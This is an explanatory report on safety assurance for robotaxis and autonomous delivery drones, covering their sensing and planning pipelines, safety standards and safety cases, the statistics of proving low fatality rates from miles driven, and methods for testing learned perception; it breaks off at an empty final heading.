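# Safety assurance for driverless vehicles and autonomous drones

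## How driverless vehicles and drones work and what safety assurance means

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or lorry that software, rather than a person, steers, accelerates and brakes. An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that flies itself, usually a small one following a planned route. Both are in daily commercial use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Zipline, whose drones first carried blood and medical samples in Rwanda and Ghana, has made more than 2.5 million deliveries. Wing, a Google offshoot, has made almost half a million and Amazon about 16,000, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*.

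Safety assurance means building justified confidence, open to challenge by others, that a driverless vehicle or autonomous drone is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the difficulty comes from learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Following a single moment of operation on the road and another in the air helps show where these components sit and what can go wrong in them.

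### A robotaxi approaches a crossing

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a pedestrian crossing at dusk. A parked van hides a woman with a pushchair who is about to step off the pavement into the road.

An automated driving system (ADS) controls a driverless vehicle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

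A driverless vehicle must first sense its surroundings. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture the colour of a traffic light or the wording of a sign, and radar measures the speed of moving things, even through rain or fog that obscures a camera's view. The sensors overlap by design, and Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar where dirt or weather limits what a camera can see. The raw output of these sensors is brightness, distance and speed, which does not by itself identify an object as a pedestrian.

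Perception turns those measurements into objects such as a van, a kerb, a person or a green light. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) separates sensed properties, which an instrument measures directly, from derived properties, which software works out from them. The presence of the woman with the pushchair is a derived property, and the method for deriving it is nearly always learned. Engineers run a neural network on a very large set of example scenes and adjust it until its outputs match the right answers.

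Localisation runs alongside perception and estimates where the car is and which way it points. A common method combines data from satellite positioning and motion sensors with a match between lidar measurements and a stored map, so it relies more on geometry than on machine learning. Waymo uses its detailed map as an additional input alongside its sensors, which frees computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. A localisation error of one metre puts the crossing in the wrong place for every later step.

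An account of a Waymo talk (AI Engineer, 2025) divides those later steps into prediction, which forecasts how the scene will change, and planning, which chooses turns, acceleration and steering. At the crossing, prediction must estimate the probability that the woman will step out, and planning must choose a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Prediction is usually learned. Planning used to consist mostly of hand-written rules and optimisation, but developers increasingly train it too. Control, which converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, generally remains conventional engineering. The cycle repeats many times a second with fresh sensor data.

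If a computer fails or heavy snow falls, the system's fallback is to try to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault, the car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane.

### When one network does most of the work

Some systems combine these steps. In a pure end-to-end design, a single network turns raw pixels into steering commands, and perception, prediction and planning happen implicitly inside it, with no separate module for each.

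A modular system might give its planner a fixed record for each nearby vehicle, listing its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that such a record will keep some details of little use and discard others that matter. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the publication that nobody can simply list the variables sufficient for good driving. A network that learns its own internal description avoids this problem, but it leaves engineers without intermediate outputs they can readily inspect. If a pure end-to-end car fails to brake for the woman, they cannot easily tell whether the network missed her or detected her and misjudged where she was going.

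Waymo takes an intermediate approach. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes that require general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where turning round may be the right choice even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to produce forecasts and candidate trajectories. Engineers can train the whole chain together, as in an end-to-end system, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features that other software can check.

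A separate onboard layer then tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It is a runtime monitor, a component that checks another during operation and can trigger a safer response. This arrangement looks sound, although the only detailed description is Waymo's own. Waymo describes the checking layer as itself AI-based, so the layer needs safety assurance as well as the driving system it checks.

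### A delivery drone approaches a garden

Much of a drone's planning happens before take-off. Wing's software plans a route that allows for weather, known obstacles and airspace restrictions, and the aircraft does not proceed if its automated checks find something unexpected (Wing, 2021). Localisation in the air must include height. McDermid and colleagues use altitude as their example of a derived property. A barometer measures pressure, and software converts this to altitude, without needing machine learning, after correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure.

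A route plan cannot account for every aircraft a drone might meet, such as an unannounced helicopter, so drones need detect and avoid, the function of noticing other aircraft and keeping clear of them. Amazon's MK30 drone does this with cameras and algorithms trained to identify aircraft, people, animals and obstacles. Zipline's engineers instead fitted microphones to pick up the sound of approaching aircraft, a project that sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023) traces back to 2018.

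Delivering a package to a garden poses a problem similar to the one at the crossing. Amazon's MK30 drone descends, opens its doors and drops the package from about 13 feet, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025). The software first has to establish that the spot is clear, and satellite pictures may not show a trampoline or clothes line. In a 2019 account of an earlier model, Amazon described using two methods in parallel, stereo vision, which computes distance from the difference between camera views, and algorithms trained to detect people and animals from above. Amazon counted wires among the hardest things to detect at low altitude.

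Zipline's newer home-delivery drone avoids part of this problem by hovering about 260 feet up and lowering a pod on a line. The pod uses two infrared cameras for depth, a colour camera and small thrusters to steer itself towards a target about the size of a lounge chair. The aircraft stays away from people and washing lines, but a learned or partly learned system still has to distinguish a patio from a swimming pool.

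Fallback is harder in the air, since an aircraft cannot pull over. On the MK30, a separate computer monitors the main flight controller. If it detects an anomaly, it can pass control to a backup and start a return to base. Zipline's older fixed-wing model carries a parachute for emergencies, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment* (2026). Drone companies have published much less about their software than Waymo has, so outsiders can say with less confidence which steps between camera and motor the companies have trained and which they have programmed.

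### Where the systems operate, and what people still do

Every safety claim holds only under certain conditions. For road vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the places, weather, speeds, times of day and road features for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An ODD can be much wider, but the system still has to detect when conditions move outside it, as they might if rain starts or lane markings disappear during a trip.

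SAE International also grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, it performs the whole driving task within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over, usually with at least several seconds' notice. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without that person, which is why robotaxis belong at this level. Level 5 removes the restriction to an ODD. The levels describe the roles designers have given the human and the machine, not how well the system drives.

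For drones, the important distinction is whether the operator can see the aircraft. Flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) makes delivery over several miles possible. In the United States, companies have needed individual approvals for these flights. A proposed general rule, Part 108, would cover flights at or below 400 feet, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which has been under regulatory review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

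"Without human intervention" means without continuous human control, so people still have a role. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person only supplies information or advice. For instance, if a car stops for an object in its lane, an assistant looking through its cameras might identify an empty bag and tell the system to proceed, but the ADS still does the driving. Wing's individual flights do not require human interaction, and its remote pilots oversee many at once. Slides Wing presented at the International Civil Aviation Organization give a ratio of one pilot to 32 aircraft. Under the Part 108 proposal, flight coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the aircraft directly (DLA Piper, 2025).

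Vehicles and aircraft can also exchange information without a person relaying it. Such peer communication might have helped at the crossing, where a roadside camera could have had a clear view behind the van and cooperative perception would have combined its data with the car's own. Many aircraft already broadcast their satellite-derived position, altitude and speed through a radio system called ADS-B, but it cannot help detect an aircraft that carries no transmitter. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* explains that the company's drones give way to emergency-service drones, sometimes automatically through a shared traffic-management system and sometimes after staff coordinate manually.

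### Why ordinary safety engineering falls short

Engineers have an established method for making dangerous machines safe. They list the hazards, write requirements to prevent each one, assign the requirements to components, and test whether the components meet them. If something goes wrong, they look for a broken part or a mistaken requirement.

ISO 26262 is the standard for the functional safety of electronics in cars, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. These ratings together give a grade from A to D, with D the most demanding. An airbag that fires unprompted can get a D, while the loss of both rear lights gets an A. Events that rate below A need only ordinary quality management.

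In the example of the woman with the pushchair, the cameras and computer are working and the program runs as written, but the detector still outputs no pedestrian, perhaps because the training data held few pushchairs at dusk. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and a second standard, ISO 21448, covers it under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The standard addresses hazards that arise when a system without any fault is not good enough for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse by people.

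Engineers cannot write a complete requirement for what a driverless vehicle must recognise. "Recognise every pedestrian" leaves open whether a person lying in the road counts, or a child of whom only a foot is visible, or a reflection in a shop window, and no list of such cases will ever be complete. McDermid and colleagues regard it as basic to autonomy that machines pursue objectives people can define only partly or implicitly. A human driver fills in the missing detail from a lifetime of living among other people, but a trained network has only its training examples, which take the place of a written specification. Driverless trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway largely avoid the problem because barriers keep people off the track and signalling controls the traffic.

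*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026), shows how the two kinds of analysis can give different results for the same feature. Its example is a Level 2 feature, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, switching on where it should not. Under the malfunction analysis, this called only for ordinary quality management, because the driver remained responsible. In the analysis for functional insufficiency, there was a risk of severe injury, because perception software could misjudge the road as suitable. A team that skipped the second analysis because of the mild result in the first would have missed the hazard. The case is a worked illustration in which the remaining risk is assumed to be too high, so it cannot show how common such gaps are. Such a gap would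 matter more in a robotaxi, which has no driver aboard to correct the mistake.

Both standards concern road vehicles, but the distinction between malfunctions and insufficiencies also applies to drones. A seized motor is a malfunction, while a working camera system that misses a clothes line has an insufficiency. McDermid and colleagues draw a further distinction, useful for both driverless vehicles and drones, between errors in the system's picture of the world and decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect.

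The failure of a single part can still kill someone, so engineers still need the older methods for finding such failures. But Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) argue in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and that developers also need standards that call for an argument about the safety of the whole system.

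### Safety cases and the evidence they draw on

That argument is the safety case. McDermid and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. It is the usual way to present the results of safety assurance so that a regulator or a sceptical engineer can challenge them. Because the argument is specific to an environment, a case made for one city in dry weather does not transfer to another city in snow. The argument also needs a criterion for "acceptably safe". One principle that Abbaspour and colleagues list under ISO 21448 is positive risk balance, which requires the safety gained to outweigh any new risk the system brings. Developers then break the overall criterion into targets for particular kinds of situation, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle.

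Several kinds of evidence are relevant to that pedestrian's safety. Tests on recorded and labelled data measure how often a detector misses people in scenes like those recorded. Mathematical proof can establish that a car following a given rule will always be able to stop in time, provided that its brakes and the people around it behave as assumed. Simulation lets engineers find out what the car would do if the woman stepped out half a second earlier, which would be too dangerous to try on a street. The simulation method matters because other road users react to the car in closed-loop simulation but not in a plain replay of recorded traffic. Experiments on communication test whether a warning from a roadside camera would arrive soon enough, and be accurate enough, to change the outcome.

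These methods examine the system in chosen conditions, whereas operating records cover whatever conditions it meets in service. Those records can show whether a fleet crashes less often than human drivers do on comparable roads. Statistical analysis determines how many miles or flights are needed for a meaningful comparison, and the number is very large for rare events such as deaths. The comparison is harder for drones because there is no obvious human pilot to compare with, for example, a drone that delivers food to gardens. Accident investigations start from a single failure and reconstruct its causes, which may lie in a detector, a maintenance routine or an assumption that everyone had accepted before the crash.

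## How much failure-free operation would prove safety

Driving a long way without killing anyone is evidence that a fleet is safe. A short calculation gives the strength of that evidence from the distance driven, the number of deaths and a benchmark rate. Its assumptions rarely hold exactly for a fleet whose software and territory keep changing.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability r of a death, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r looks for a clean run so long that a fleet with rate r would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

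n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

So the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between deaths at the benchmark rate, with no deaths. The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no safer than the benchmark would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this fleet is safe, which also depends on other evidence.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Testing for more common outcomes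 takes far less driving. A fleet would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate of reported injuries was no higher than that of human drivers.

The 275-million-mile requirement depends on the confidence level and on the human death rate used as the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. The human death rate changes over time. Americans had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and a recent figure is 1.26. A higher benchmark rate shortens the required distance, which would be about 238 million miles at a rate of 1.26.

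Safe fleets can also fail the test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of completing that distance without one. The test can continue after a death, but it then requires more miles. The multiplier in the formula rises from 3.0 to 4.7 with one death and to 6.3 with two, and at the 2013 rate two deaths would raise the required distance to about 580 million miles.

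### Why small improvements take so long to show

A fleet slightly safer than human drivers will have nearly as many deaths as they do, so the tester has to distinguish a small difference from chance. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root. If 100 deaths are expected at the human rate and the fleet has 95, the difference of five is well within the chance variation of about ten.

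Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance required as

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²

where λ is the fleet's true death rate and H is the human rate. The constant z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the driving. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the hundred cars. After 5 billion miles it would have only an even chance of showing its advantage. For a fleet 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion miles.

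The formula uses a normal approximation, which suits counts above about 30 and breaks down for large improvements. For a fleet 80% safer, it gives about 177 million miles, which is less than even a perfect fleet needs. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. That is too far for a test fleet to drive, but not for a large commercial one. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026. Because Waymo accumulated those miles in service, they don't overturn Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that developers cannot establish a low death rate by test driving before release.

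### Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles

Waymo has driven close to 275 million miles, but its vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes, so the zero-failure formula does not apply. The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. A speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the second fatal crash, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him.

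By September 2025 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, so the two crashes give a rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles. That rate is very uncertain, with an exact 95% Poisson interval (the standard range for counts of rare independent events) of about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported a comparison by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, in which Waymo appeared worse than human drivers, with one fatality for about every 64 million miles, compared with one for about every 80 million for American drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that these figures have different units. The human figure counts deaths across all vehicles, while the Waymo figure counts every fatal crash that included a Waymo. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles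 and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200,000 miles driven, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100,000 miles.

Two methods make the comparison consistent. The first counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on both sides of the comparison. The second, which the safety engineer Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon favours, divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so Waymo accounts for a third of the Tempe death and a seventh of the San Francisco death.

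| Unit | Waymo, 127 million miles | Waymo rate per 100 million miles | US human rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 2 | 1.6 | about 1.8 |
| Deaths, divided among the vehicles | 0.47 | 0.4 | about 1.26 |

Waymo does better than human drivers on both rows, but two crashes are too few to support a firm conclusion. On the first row, the interval allows for a fleet anywhere from about nine times safer than human drivers to three times more dangerous. The Argument concedes that the deaths alone do not show which is safer, and relies on injuries and airbag deployments, which are frequent enough to compare. Waymo also accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

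It is fair to count crashes that Waymo did not obviously cause when comparing it with human drivers, because the human figures include blameless drivers too. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, also points out that courts can take years to assign blame and that settlements may leave the matter open. Counting every crash on both sides avoids waiting for those verdicts.

Updating the calculation to June 2026 requires the number of fatal crashes as well as the new mileage, but Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. If the number of fatal crashes were still two, the rate would be 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.7, which would still include the human rate of 1.8. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a later death in Dallas, where a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo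 in the opposite lane. This calculation excludes that death because it happened in August, in a city outside the five that make up the mileage.

Koopman estimates, according to Zipper, that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. This is plausible because human drivers, at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, would have about 25 deaths over that distance, and 16 or fewer in a driverless fleet would show an improvement at 95% confidence. So 2 billion miles would be enough to show a reduction of about a third, but not one of 10%.

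### One in a billion hours, and why small drones differ

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. Under certification guidance for large passenger aircraft, any single catastrophic failure condition, such as one that destroys the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft.

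In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among system-safety specialists, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND study mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had worked on the same problem in aerospace more than 20 years earlier. Aircraft makers show that they meet the target mostly by argument. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. That reasoning works for pumps that wear out, but two copies of the same program can fail in the same way at the same moment. It helps little with a learned component unless the backup is different enough to fail in different circumstances.

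Regulators do not apply the billion-hour figure to every risk from small delivery drones, because these drones carry no one and most of their crashes would kill no one. The risk to people on the ground is the crash rate multiplied by the chance that a crash kills someone. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours and one crash in 1,000 is fatal. That makes one fatal crash in 10 million hours, but supporting the claimed crash rate would take only 30,000 hours without a crash, which a manufacturer can fly. The chance that a crash kills someone depends on the drone's weight and speed and on how many people are below, so it changes with the route. A collision with a crewed aircraft could kill many people at once, so the acceptable rate for such collisions has to be much lower.

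Delivery records give weaker assurance than their size suggests. If none of Zipline's 2.5 million deliveries had killed anyone, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.2 in a million deliveries are fatal.

### When old miles stop counting

All these figures assume that past driving resembles future driving. The death rate can vary from street to street, because the formula can bound the average over a mixture of streets, but the mixture has to stay the same. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Miles driven on those streets provide little evidence about motorways, where the hazards and speeds are different.

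Failures may not be independent either, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at once for the same reason and blocked junctions. If deaths came in clusters of four, the same death rate would mean a quarter as many fatal events, and the failure-free run would have to be four times as long, or 1.1 billion miles.

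The most disputed assumption is that the software stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that every software update and every change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come as often as weekly. In Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he says a company could complete 300 million miles without a death even though a change the day before had made its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver. He therefore wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates.

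Statistical proof would be impossible if the mileage count restarted from zero with every software release. Waymo averaged about 3.7 million miles a week between September 2025 and June 2026. With weekly releases, a week without a death would show only that the rate was below about 80 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 70 times the human rate.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the record would reduce statistical power. This is a fair defence of a claim about the past, because if the whole fleet crashed less over several years, it did so whatever software it ran. Waymo recognises that the pooled record doesn't settle whether the next release is safe, and relies on separate testing and review of each release for that.

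Koopman is right that an update can undo a good record, but that does not make the record worthless. Most updates leave much of the system unchanged, and a long series of releases without a serious regression is some evidence that the process producing them is reliable. It is hard to decide how much of the old evidence to keep after an update.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

With Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before seeing the operating record, then uses the record to revise them. Littlewood and Strigini framed the aviation problem this way in 1993. One of them recalls in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had in a claimed one-in-a-billion failure rate.

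In Bayesian inference, an assessor can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient starting distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed, limits that freedom. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example that with probability θ the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief.

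Let p be the rate the fleet has to beat. After n miles without a failure, the least favourable distribution puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate the stated belief allows. It puts the rest just above p, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the fleet meets the lower rate needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it has a lower death rate than human drivers. One who begins at 50% needs 300 million miles, slightly more than the classical formula requires, and one who begins at 10% needs 524 million. Strong prior evidence can thus replace a great deal of driving. In aviation, nearly all the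 confidence has to come from prior evidence. With a one-in-a-billion target, an ε one-tenth of that and a starting confidence of 50%, 10,000 hours of flying without a failure would raise the confidence to only 50.0002%.

If a death occurs, the assessor must also justify a lower limit on the failure rate. Otherwise the least favourable distribution could place all the favourable belief on a failure rate of zero, which a single failure would rule out.

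The same cautious reasoning can carry evidence across updates. If there is a 95% probability that the old version beats the benchmark, and a 99% probability that an update makes it no worse, then the probability that the new version beats the benchmark is at least 94%. That minimum falls to 85% after ten such updates and to 43% after a year of weekly updates, unless new driving or testing restores it. This approach lies between Koopman's reset and Waymo's pooling, and it shows how much each update could reduce confidence.

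The starting belief has to come from outside the method, through tests on data, mathematical proof, simulation (including accelerated testing of rare events) or experience with earlier versions, and the assessor must not count the same miles twice. The method also assumes a stable failure rate while the new miles accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other evidence in aviation could justify confidence in a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Matching human drivers is a much less extreme claim, but an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in it must still justify that figure.

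## Testing learned perception and localisation on data

Tests on recorded and labelled data can provide part of the starting confidence that a Bayesian assessor needs. These tests are easy to repeat after every update. They measure the mistake rate on one dataset, and getting from that rate to a claim about crashes takes a long argument.

### AMLAS and the stop-sign detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building that argument. Its six stages together produce a safety case for one learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with an example detector that finds stop signs in camera images.

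In the first stage, engineers set the scope by working out what the detector must achieve. They start from the number of stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles, the number of signs on the route, the number of frames the camera takes of each sign, and the car's worst braking distance. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The evidence for this stage is the reasoning that links the vehicle's requirements to the detector's, which assumes that the hazard analysis overlooked nothing. It also relies on the planning software to ignore signs that appear for a single frame, because a 1% false-alarm rate at ten frames a second allows a phantom stop sign every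 ten seconds on average.

In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into measures that a developer can test. The example combines all three into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must maintain across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Expert review or simulation provides evidence that the measures preserve the intent of the requirements. The remaining assumption is that a detector with a good score is safe.

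The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, so developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Completeness is the hardest of the four requirements to meet. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage, make 1,728 combinations, although some could never occur. Even a dataset that covered them all would be incomplete, because the list of conditions leaves out cases such as a picture of a stop sign on the side of a bus.

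Labelling errors limit what a test can show. In the example, trained staff draw a box around each sign and a reviewer checks a random sample. If 1% of labels are wrong, the test cannot support a claim that the detector misses only 0.1% of signs. A labeller may also overlook an object in thick fog, and the test then does not count a miss if the detector fails to find it.

The fourth stage covers training. Developers record why they chose a type of network and its settings, train many candidates, and pick one that balances misses against false alarms. Their evidence is these records and the results on an internal test set. Because they chose the network partly for its score on that set, the score is likely to overstate how well it performs on new data.

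The fifth stage therefore uses separate verification data that the developers have never seen and that deliberately over-represents hard cases. In the example, testers add artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90, which happens at 0.5 on the fog model's scale. This result supports the claim only if real fog affects the camera as the artificial fog does and fog on the route stays below that level.

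In the sixth stage, engineers install the network on the car's computer and repeat the tests, because compressing a network to fit smaller hardware can make it less accurate. They also record the conditions that must hold in service, such as the type of camera, and plan how to monitor them.

Paterson and colleagues accept that important questions remain open, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. AMLAS sets out which arguments a developer should make but does not specify what score is good enough.

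### Why average precision is a poor safety measure

Average precision combines recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are real. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and lowering the score required to report an object usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision averages it over types of object. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

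A detector can meet the target in the AMLAS example without meeting the requirement behind it. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms has an average precision of about 0.90, but the first stage required it to find 95%.

Average precision covers every confidence threshold, while a car in service uses only one. It gives a pedestrian 10 metres ahead the same weight as one 100 metres away on the far pavement. It also treats each image separately, so it does not show whether the misses are scattered or all involve the same person. The score is useful for comparing two versions of a network, but a safety argument needs a measure tied to a particular hazard.

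### From a crash limit to a miss rate

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, derive such measures from the vehicle downwards. Their template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among dangerous patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with a sequence of mistakes that could cause a crash in it. Its contribution to the risk is

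frequency of the situation × probability of the mistakes in that situation × probability that they cause a crash

Engineers then split the middle term by conditions that make perception harder, such as rain or crowding, and express it as a rate of mistakes per frame, which they can measure on data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses similar logic. If a safe response depends on perceiving an intruding object, perception must not fail more often than the response is allowed to.

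The worked case is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector running at ten frames a second. A tracker loses the vehicle only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Physical modelling and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption to braking is 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

Salay and colleagues tested the detector on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. It missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. They raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error, then calculated the probability of 14 or more misses in an approach of 55 frames. They cautiously assumed that any 14 misses would cause a crash and that a stopped car waits at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart. This gave a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷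 on the crash probability.

That bound is per frame, so at ten frames a second it allows one crash in about 126 hours, or roughly 5,000 kilometres at 40 km/h, which no robotaxi company could accept. The true rate could be far lower because several of the inputs are pessimistic. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound, although they make up only 3.5% of the data and the detector did slightly better in them. Only 67 crowded frames had a car ahead, so the allowance for sampling error was large. The easiest improvement would be to collect more crowded scenes before retraining the network.

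### When misses come in runs

The ISCaP calculation treats each frame as an independent trial, and this assumption can change the answer greatly. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses pedestrians in 1% of frames. A one-second blackout requires ten misses in a row, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the misses are independent.

Now suppose the detector finds 99 of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never finds the hundredth, perhaps because she wears an unusual coat. The miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the probability of a blackout is now 1% per pedestrian. A test on separate images gives both detectors the same score.

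Real detectors lie between these extremes. Frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame usually hides her in the next. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent when a car is unusual, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognised, the probability of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the figure they calculated.

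The length of a detection gap also matters more for safety than the average miss rate. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often stopped reducing collisions once the detection rate reached about 75%. The duration of the gaps had a much larger effect. Developers should therefore test on continuous sequences and report the longest gaps for each pedestrian as well as the average miss rate.

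### A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

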